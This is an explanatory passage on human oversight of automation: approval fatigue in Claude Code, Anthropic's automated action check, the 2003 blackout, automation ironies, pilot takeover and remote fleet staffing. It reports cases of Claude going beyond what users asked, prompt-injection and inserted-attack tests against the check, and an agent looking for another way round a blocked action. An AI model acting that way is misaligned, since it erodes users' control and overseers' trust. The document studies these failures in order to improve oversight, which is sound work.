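It is less certain how far any of this applies to a working plant. Moray quotes the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who points out that laboratory subjects are relatively untrained, follow specific instructions and have little at stake, while real operators are usually highly trained, choose their own strategies and may face enormous consequences. Those differences might make real operators more careful, but their machines also fail far less often than the one in the cockpit experiment, so they get fewer reminders to check.

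### One dangerous command among many

Software agents have made a different kind of review common, in which the user answers repeated requests for permission rather than watching for a rare signal. Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer, and it originally asked for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each request stops the work, and the quickest way to restart it is to click "approve."

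Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how much such users miss. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving the request was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

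The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also put the same commands to its automated check, a language model that judges an agent's actions before they run, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
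|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The check's rate did not change with session length. If the chance of catching a lasting fault at each weekly review fell from 17% to 5%, the average wait under the delay formula would rise from about five weeks to more than 19. Part of the testers' decline may reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who approve everything quickly get there soonest. The low starting rate is the more serious finding, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

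The comparison warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers leave it running for longer. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer with a customer database to protect might read more closely. But people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual.

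The experiment also counted only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false alarm rate. Anthropic had measured that rate for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions. That version missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

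In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request for Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

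Two outside firms have tested the check, but neither did so independently of Anthropic. Apollo Research worked with the company on a pilot that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. With the check running, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so it could have lowered their success rate only slightly.

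The automated check also did better in Anthropic's records of real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions under one mode than under the other, that mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic has since made the check the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

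### Fewer and larger items

In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests. This alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. We learn more from how people avoid the requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

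Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This might suggest that people should review fewer and larger items. Plans come up less often than commands, are easier to read, and arrive while the user is still thinking about the purpose of the work.

The two rejection rates do not prove this, because plans and commands are different things to approve. A user may reject a plan because it would build the wrong feature, even if nothing in it is dangerous. Larger items also contain more to object to. If a plan covers 16 actions and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user will object to something in 39% of plans without paying any more attention. Neither rate measures how many bad items people approve. A fairer test would hide the same dangerous command in a single request for some testers and in a plan for others, then compare how many caught it.

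Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, see bundling as a way people lose control. They expect commanders who face more machine recommendations than they can handle to combine them into higher-level decisions, and argue that this inevitably makes commanders less aware of what they are deciding. Smaller items do not solve the problem if there are too many of them. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each bombing target proposed by an AI system, dozens of times a day, and felt that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval."

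Their commanders cannot slow the flow of decisions, but a software developer usually can. The contents of the bundle also matter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose that an agent finish one logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. This works for changes the reviewer can undo, but the reviewer needs to decide on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them.

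### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues have a larger complaint, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that the person who supervises an agent is usually also the person who wants the work done, so every careful check delays the result. The agent also produces reasoning, plans and commands faster than anyone can read them. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The more they rely on the agent, the less they practice the skills needed to judge it.

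Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk but have not measured. Developers often train models on human feedback. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary without reading it closely, and the developer counts this approval as a success, training rewards summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then read the next summary even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it.

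Decades of experiments support the claim that attention fades within a session, but there is much less evidence that supervising agents does lasting damage to a person's judgment. For the second claim, Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts of losing focus. They also cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though writing an essay with help is a different activity from checking somebody else's work.

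One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as users did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as a plan unfolds. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that reading an explanation uses the attention that is already running out, and that the explanation may be wrong.

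The most practical response is to let machines do the routine checking. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, it would block about nine of the ten dangerous ones and 40 safe ones. A person who reviewed only those 49 would find a dangerous command in every five or six, instead of one in 1,000, which should make it much easier to stay alert. However, nobody would review the one dangerous command that the check missed.

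Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but for properties that do not require judgment. Anthropic's check goes further by deciding whether the user has consented to an action, and it makes most of its mistakes there. It sends few of its decisions to a person. After a block, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because the check is also automated and usually right, users may become complacent about it too.

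### What might restore attention

Shorter sessions have the most direct support, since a half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. But a break can only return people to their starting level, so shorter sessions are worth having when a rested reviewer is good at the task. Anthropic's testers would still have blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands if they had stopped before they tired.

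Another remedy is to give people part of the work back from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports that people monitored automation better when a task moved between the computer and the person as conditions changed. This held whether the changes were based on a preset model or on the person's own performance.

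An experiment in the 1992 Navy report suggests that people can take a task back from a computer with little loss of performance. People did three cockpit tasks by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do one of them for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the return to manual work, although each task had only six people. While the computer was in charge, people reported noticing between a quarter and a half of the small errors that the experimenters had built into its work. A developer might do something similar by writing one part of each project without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this kind of rotation, but writing part of a software project is very different from doing a cockpit task for ten minutes.

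Airport baggage screening uses planted test items, with software inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a planted test with one item per person, and it shows how well the method can measure attention. Measuring a single reviewer takes a long time. If someone receives one planted item a day and catches half of them, it takes about 100 working days to establish that their true detection rate is between 40% and 60%.

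The older experiments give reasons to doubt that planted items also improve attention. Mackworth's clock skipped 36 times an hour, and people still got worse at noticing the skips. In the cockpit experiment, people with more failures to find did no better, but people whose computer varied in reliability did. A steady supply of planted errors might therefore help less than an irregular one. Telling reviewers how they did may also help, as Mackworth found in later work. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use records of these results to judge staff, and that people tend to work towards whatever is measured. Reviewers could get better at spotting planted errors without getting better at spotting real faults.

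Adding a second reviewer is the most obvious remedy, but it can help less than expected. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 25%. In practice, their misses are likely to overlap more than chance would predict, so the pair would catch less than that. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that the tendency to follow an imperfect decision aid affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

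In Anthropic's figures, human testers and the automated check together would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. The shortfall suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognize.

A second look is more likely to help if the reviewer does not start from the conclusions of the first. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Anthropic applies a similar rule to its automated check, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic added those explanations and the results of earlier actions, the check became worse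 at catching cases where Claude had overstepped.

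## Alarms, handover and taking back control

Someone who approves an agent's commands is already at the screen, but the engineer on call for a pump may be asleep or busy elsewhere when the bearing overheats. Returning to a machine that has been running unattended takes five steps: the system detects that it needs help, an alarm reaches someone, and that person works out what is going on, decides what to do and does it.

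Each step can fail. A sensor on one bearing will not detect heat in another. The alarm can sound in an empty room, go to someone who can't repair pumps, or arrive among 20 others. The engineer who answers it did not see what led up to it and may mistake a symptom for the cause. Even with the right diagnosis, the engineer may hesitate to stop a pump that a hospital depends on. Someone who has not switched to the spare pump by hand for three years may take half an hour to do it when the plan allows ten minutes.

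### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across eight northeastern states and into Canada. The Los Angeles Times, in *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, called it the largest outage in North American history. Operators at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the failure began, were at their desks all afternoon. But nobody can watch every reading from a large grid at once, so they relied on alarms to show them where to look, as an on-call engineer does.

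A second organization, the Midwest ISO (MISO), coordinated reliability across the wider region. Its software estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, and a second program used the estimate to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power plant. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, shows how both organizations lost their warnings on the same afternoon:

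| Time | FirstEnergy | MISO |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | Software gives a bad estimate; an analyst turns off its automatic run to find out why |
| 13:07 | | Software works again, but the automatic run is still off |
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm arrives | |
| 14:40 | | Staff discover that the automatic run is off and restore it, but the software fails again |
| 14:54 | Backup alarm server stops | |
| 15:05 | First major line fails | |
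| 15:32 | Second major line fails | |
| 15:41 | Third major line fails | Software produces a valid analysis |
| 15:42 | An operator reports that the computers are not updating | |
| 16:04 | | Software is fully automatic again |
| 16:06 | Cascade begins | |

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new readings accumulated until they overflowed its buffers. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct data and sending it to neighboring companies. The Task Force points out that engineers can set up an alarm system to warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's lacked this feature. Its operators saw no new alarms, just as they would have if there had been no problems to report.

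The automatic warnings that did go out went to IT staff, not to the control room operators who needed them. When the server hosting the alarm program failed at 14:41, the system paged an IT engineer, and it did so again when the backup failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the control room about the failure, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

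A neighboring utility, AEP, also warned the operators by telephone. It called at 14:32 about a line between the two companies that had tripped and come back into service, and again at 15:19 to confirm the event. FirstEnergy's operator answered that they had received no alarms and so saw no problem. The alarm system had failed, but he treated the lack of alarms as evidence against people who had seen the fault. On the control room wall, several chart recorders were drawing flat lines because their data had stopped, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

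At MISO, the analyst fixed the original error but forgot to turn the automatic run back on before going to lunch. The software missed about 18 scheduled runs before anyone noticed. It then failed again because its model did not include the loss of a line in southern Ohio, and a MISO operator wrongly insisted that the line was in service. The Task Force counts MISO's tools as effectively out of service for nearly four hours. MISO still considered them under development and so did not yet fully depend on them, but it was the organization best placed to notice that FirstEnergy was in trouble.

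Sixty minutes passed between the loss of the first major line and the start of the cascade. For the first 37 minutes, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their own system was failing, and they did not declare an emergency at any point in the hour. The Task Force concluded that they could still have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06. That would have been difficult in the time left, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies and had never experienced a major disturbance.

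NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the electricity industry's investigation, traces the causes to the decisions and inaction of people and organizations, and objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed." FirstEnergy's history supports this view. Its staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, so the company had good reason to want a warning if it failed again.

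### Silence and heartbeats

An alarm that sounds only when something is wrong is silent both when all is well and when the alarm is broken. A broken alarm is therefore a hidden failure, like a spare pump that will not start.

Engineers deal with this by making the system send a heartbeat, a short message that it repeats at regular intervals while it is working. A separate receiver treats a break in the messages as a fault and calls a person.

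The designer has to choose how often to send the message and how many missed messages should trigger a call. Suppose a pump's controller sends a message every minute and the network loses 1% of them. If the receiver calls the engineer after a single missed message, it will make about 14 false calls a day, and the engineer will soon learn to ignore them. If it waits for three missed messages in a row, false calls fall to about one every two years, and the engineer still hears of a real failure within three minutes. This calculation assumes that messages go missing independently. A network that drops out for five minutes at a time will cause more false calls, though an engineer may want to know about those dropouts.

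A heartbeat is in effect a proof test with a very short interval, and like any proof test it reveals only the failures it covers. From 15:08, FirstEnergy's server was running again but the alarm program was not, so a heartbeat from the server would have looked healthy. A better test feeds an artificial fault into one end of the system and checks that an alarm appears on the operators' screen. If FirstEnergy had done this every five minutes, the operators would have known by about 14:20 that their alarms had stopped working, 45 minutes before the first major line failed. At MISO, a timer that alerted someone when the software had not produced a valid result for ten minutes would have revealed both the forgotten switch and the later failures.

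The receiver can also fail. It should have its own power supply and connection, so that one fault can't disable both the machine and the receiver. A third device watching the receiver could fail too, so one solution is for the machine to expect a reply to its heartbeat and enter its safe state when the replies stop. A failed receiver then interrupts service instead of leaving the machine running with no way to alert anyone.

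### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system is not working properly. Researchers still cite the paper when they study machines that take over most of a person's job.

Her argument starts with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator out of the system. They automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including situations they could not foresee or did not know how to handle. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and can make the remaining parts harder.

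Automation also removes the practice that operators need for the tasks it leaves to them. Someone who used to control the process by hand all day and now only monitors it gradually loses that skill. When they have to take over, the process is probably already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual but have less than they used to. Bainbridge thought that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills.

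Bainbridge's second point concerns knowledge of the current situation. An operator who has been controlling a process for hours knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next, while someone who has just arrived has to build up that knowledge. She observed that operators in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who answers an alarm has to act without this preparation.

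She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. But a simulator can reproduce only faults that somebody has thought of. Operators also need a general understanding of the process, because designers leave them to handle the faults that nobody predicted. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so seldom intervene.

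One weakness of the argument is that we can infer little from it about the total number of accidents. Automation may prevent far more emergencies than it makes worse, even if operators handle the remaining ones less well than manual operators would have. Bainbridge's ironies are a reason to doubt a safety plan that relies on the human as a backup, but they don't show that the plant was safer without automation.

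### Rebuilding the picture

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in an experiment on what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People made route decisions in a car navigation task, either alone or with an expert system, a program that gives advice on a specialist subject. The five levels of automation ranged from none to a system that made the whole decision. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

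People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been deciding for themselves. They were no worse at reporting the basic facts, but they had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following the system's solution.

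This suggests that a better display will help only up to a point, since the people in the experiment already had the facts. But route planning is a fairly easy test, and the participants had been out of the loop for only one experimental session, rather than weeks. Endsley later called the wider problem the automation conundrum. As *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the more reliable the automation, the less its operators know about its current state and the less able they are to step in.

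Research on automated driving has measured how long people take to resume control. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or other device.

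Most of those experiments involved emergencies. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control in a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour when nothing was wrong. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds and were longer when they had been doing something else. At that speed, a car covers about 85 meters in 2.7 seconds and about 800 in 25.7.

A fast takeover may also be a poor one. These studies usually measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or a pedal, which can happen well before the driver understands what is on the road. In an experiment that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control. Saghafian and colleagues cite an earlier review's estimate that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over. A system designed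 around the 2.7-second average gives drivers only enough time to touch the controls, and about half of them need longer even for that.

All these people were awake and in the driver's seat. Someone who has to wake up or travel takes longer to notice a problem and to understand it, and only the machine can act in the meantime.

### Rusty skills

Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence on how skills fade, since they fly mostly on autopilot but must be able to land by hand. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and move the controls was rusty but mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practiced.

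The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When the researchers took away the moving map and other aids, pilots made more frequent and more serious errors in keeping track of their position, deciding on the next navigational step and recognizing instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying tended to do better at these tasks.

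Hand-flying skill does need some practice to maintain. A 2010 simulator study of airline pilots by Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found that manual performance was related to how much the pilots had flown by hand very recently. Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so neither shows how fast skills decline. The pilots who fly by hand more often may also have been better at it to begin with.

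Manual and diagnostic skills need different practice. An engineer who switches to the spare pump by hand once a month will remember how to do it, but may still be slow to work out that the pump needs switching. To practice diagnosis, the engineer has to find the causes of realistic faults without being told them. FirstEnergy's operators could work their control system well enough on a normal day, but had no practice in recognizing that its data was wrong.

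### One pilot at the controls

Aviation regulators are considering whether an airliner can rely on one pilot during cruise while the other sleeps. Under these extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting.

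The manufacturers argue that cruise is quiet and already highly automated, and that new technology can support a lone pilot. Airbus says pilots could "better organise their presence in the cockpit." AviTrader reports the claim that aircraft such as the A350 are suitable because they exceed the minimum safety standards for certification. European rules already let one of two pilots take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The proposed rest would last two to two and a half hours.

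EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centers to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments. One used an A320 simulator to study sleep and fatigue. The other, which according to EASA took place in Munich in September 2024, used an A350 simulator to study workload and equipment failures. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings the results together.

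#### Waking the second pilot

People think less clearly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Rutten and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that it can last up to 35 minutes, and recommend that pilots not fly or take part in decisions immediately after waking. People are also poor judges of when their own sleep inertia has ended.

The simulator experiment did not find this effect. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been called back from rest. But the experiment had few participants. The recalled pilot was also already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the result shows little about pilots woken by an alarm during an emergency.

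Crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. Most also found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, and several called the rule unrealistic, especially when the pilot who had been resting was the captain. A safety case that assumes a captain will sit out the first half-hour of an emergency probably depends on a rule that crews will break.

Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. The researchers assume that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, and the pilot at the controls would have to check that it had.

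#### Noticing that the first pilot is in trouble

A pilot who falls ill or asleep may be unable to call for help, so someone or something else has to notice. In a 1971 simulation, a colleague in the next seat took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a human colleague across all kinds of impairment. Eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses and changing light, and a system that looks for illogical inputs has none to check during long periods when the pilot has no reason to touch the controls.

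Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. Even if they never missed a problem, it would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a colleague present. In the worst case, 15 minutes would pass before the check and another 35 before the resting pilot had fully recovered, and the autopilot would have to keep the aircraft safe for all 50 minutes. A quick visit could also miss subtle confusion, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

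One proposal is a device that requires the pilot to press a button at intervals, like the one that checks on train drivers. It could detect within minutes that a pilot has collapsed, but a drowsy or confused pilot might still press the button out of habit.

Drowsiness seems the more common danger. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots flying alone also reported boredom throughout. Resting one pilot at a time lets each one sleep but removes the company that helps the other stay awake.

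#### Errors, calls for help and toilet breaks

Two pilots check each other's work, and the study found no replacement for this. One pilot in the A350 experiment chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion, and the mistake was noticed only after the second pilot returned. Pilots who called their colleague back as soon as they expected the passenger's illness to add to their workload had an easier time than those who waited. This supports a low threshold for calling, though frequent calls would ruin the second pilot's rest.

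Toilet breaks were a more basic problem. The pilot flying must stay strapped in, and the trial segments lasted two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average slightly more than two hours between toilet visits. A pilot who cannot wait would have to hand the controls to someone who may still be half asleep.

#### The decision so far

Rutten and colleagues conclude that it is currently impossible to demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as two-pilot flight, not that it is more dangerous. They could not judge how well the manufacturers' new systems would work because the manufacturers had not provided details. EASA therefore limits the conclusion to current cockpits. But the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove a safeguard, and they can't meet it with a system whose details are undisclosed.

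The researchers also expected no economic benefit unless regulators extended the limits on pilots' working hours for these flights, and they saw no sign that this would happen. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 before the study came out (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Work on the technology continues, and EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

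The US Federal Aviation Administration has become stricter about a different kind of single-pilot flight, withdrawing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. As AVweb reports in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, the agency found that these jets had about twice the accident rate of comparable jets approved for one pilot. It calculated the rates per aircraft rather than per hour flown, and industry groups dispute the data. The comparison is also weak evidence about airline cruise, because the Citation pilots fly the whole trip alone, including takeoff and landing, with no colleague to wake.

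EASA now wants manufacturers to test their "smart cockpit" systems, including monitors for alertness and incapacitation, on ordinary flights with two pilots. These trials would show how often a monitor misses a drowsy pilot while a second pilot is still there to notice.

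## One overseer for many systems

A pilot flying alone looks after only one aircraft, while a remote operator often looks after dozens of machines. Employers have a strong incentive to add more, because each extra machine lowers the cost of supervising each one.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Roboticists use a simple formula for the number of machines one person can handle. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time it can run without human attention before its performance falls below an accepted level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore it to that level.

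Suppose a warehouse robot runs well for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. Each cycle lasts 35 minutes, so the robot takes up a seventh of one person's attention, and seven robots take up all of it. Fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise at once, is therefore

*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.*

Either doubling the neglect time to an hour or halving the interaction time raises the fan-out from 7 to 13. Shortening interactions with a clearer screen can therefore help as much as making the robot more capable.

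Interaction time is hard to measure with a stopwatch because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many one person can operate, then calculate interaction time using the fan-out equation. If each robot is active for 35 minutes at a time and one person can operate only five, each robot takes seven minutes of attention per active period.

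The calculated fan-out is an upper limit. A person overseeing seven of these robots has no free time, and the schedule works only if the robots need help at evenly spaced times, because if two stop at once, one has to wait.

### Time spent waiting

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected the formula for the time drones spend waiting for their operator. They thought these waits could cause a mission to fail. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in course slides about the paper, list three kinds of waiting. A drone may wait while the operator understands and solves its problem, is busy with other drones, or has yet to respond to a new situation.

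Suppose the person in the warehouse takes three minutes to notice that a robot has stopped and does nothing useful in that time. Each robot then takes up eight minutes of the person's time instead of five, and the fan-out falls from seven to 38/8, or 4.75.

Cummings and Mitchell used data from people who supervised four simulated drones with different amounts of automation. Including the time drones spent waiting for the person reduced the predicted number of drones each person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because people lost track of what was happening. The prediction fell by 36% even under management by exception, where the computer acts unless the person objects and the operator should have little to do. A fan-out of seven would drop to two machines with the larger reduction and four with the smaller. These percentages are model predictions, and four drones are too few to show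 how people would cope with 20.

### Crews of remotely piloted aircraft

A pilot and a sensor operator control each of the large drones that the US Air Force has flown over war zones. Keeping a patrol in the air around the clock therefore takes 336 hours of work a week. That is more than eight full-time jobs, not counting leave, training or the separate crew that handles takeoff and landing near the battlefield.

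Remote operation removed the danger to the pilot, but also a natural limit on the work. An aircraft with its crew on board has to land when they are exhausted, while a drone can stay up as fresh crews take over on the ground. An April 2014 report on Air Force drone pilots by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Air Force had been operating with fewer crews per patrol than it considered best and had not set a minimum. The Air Force had itself warned in its guidance that low crew ratios harm flight safety.

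Pilots in GAO's focus groups described long hours and rotating shifts that left them little time for training and disrupted their home lives. They also took part in a war during each shift and then went home to their families, and GAO criticized the Air Force for not fully analyzing the effects of this arrangement. In June 2020, GAO reported that the Air Force still had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets.

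### Why averages mislead

A company that runs delivery vehicles would hope to do much better than the Air Force. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need a two-minute answer from a person once every ten hours. They make 100 calls an hour, which take 200 minutes to answer and keep 3.3 people busy on average. If the calls arrive independently and the answers vary in length, a standard formula from telephone engineering gives the waits on an ordinary day. The last column shows what happens if one event makes every vehicle call at once.

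| People on duty | Calls that have to wait | Average wait | Time to clear 1,000 simultaneous calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | 24 seconds | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 7 | 6% | 2 seconds | 4 hours 46 minutes |
| 10 | 0.2% | under 0.1 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |

After a simultaneous call, a team of seven needs almost five hours to clear the queue, and the average vehicle waits nearly two and a half hours. On ordinary days, the same team is busy less than half the time and the average vehicle waits two seconds, so a manager who studied a year of ordinary days might well cut the team to five.

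The formula for ordinary days assumes that vehicles call independently of one another. A storm, a power failure or a faulty software update breaks that assumption because it can make many vehicles call at once, just as a shared cause can disable two spare pumps that would otherwise fail independently.

A lasting event is even worse because vehicles need help again soon after someone helps them. If each vehicle needs help every half hour instead of every ten hours, one person can serve 15 vehicles instead of 300. Seven people can then keep about 105 vehicles going, and most of the other 895 are standing still at any moment. The owner estimated neglect time correctly for normal conditions, but the event shortened it.

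### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a service much like this example. Its cars drive themselves and send a request to a remote agent when they encounter an ambiguous situation. Waymo (2026) reported in February that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though the number on the road per agent is lower because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

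That month Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Waymo replied that the average time between a request and the agent's advice, including the agent's thinking time, was "a matter of seconds." Each request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question, and agents do not watch particular cars. The car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers.

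According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents are many or few. If each of 3,000 cars needed one 30-second answer an hour, the work would occupy 25 people. At one answer every ten minutes, it would occupy 150. Waymo also declined to give the senator its operator-to-vehicle ratio, which it considers a trade secret, although anyone can calculate the ratio from two numbers the company has published.

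Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* presents Waymo's low ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle most situations alone. It claims that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. The argument is reasonable for ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that the company can cope when many cars need help at once, which is harder with few agents per car.

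The senator's office worries more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents advise the car and do not steer it, so the extra tenth of a second matters far less than a queue that adds minutes.

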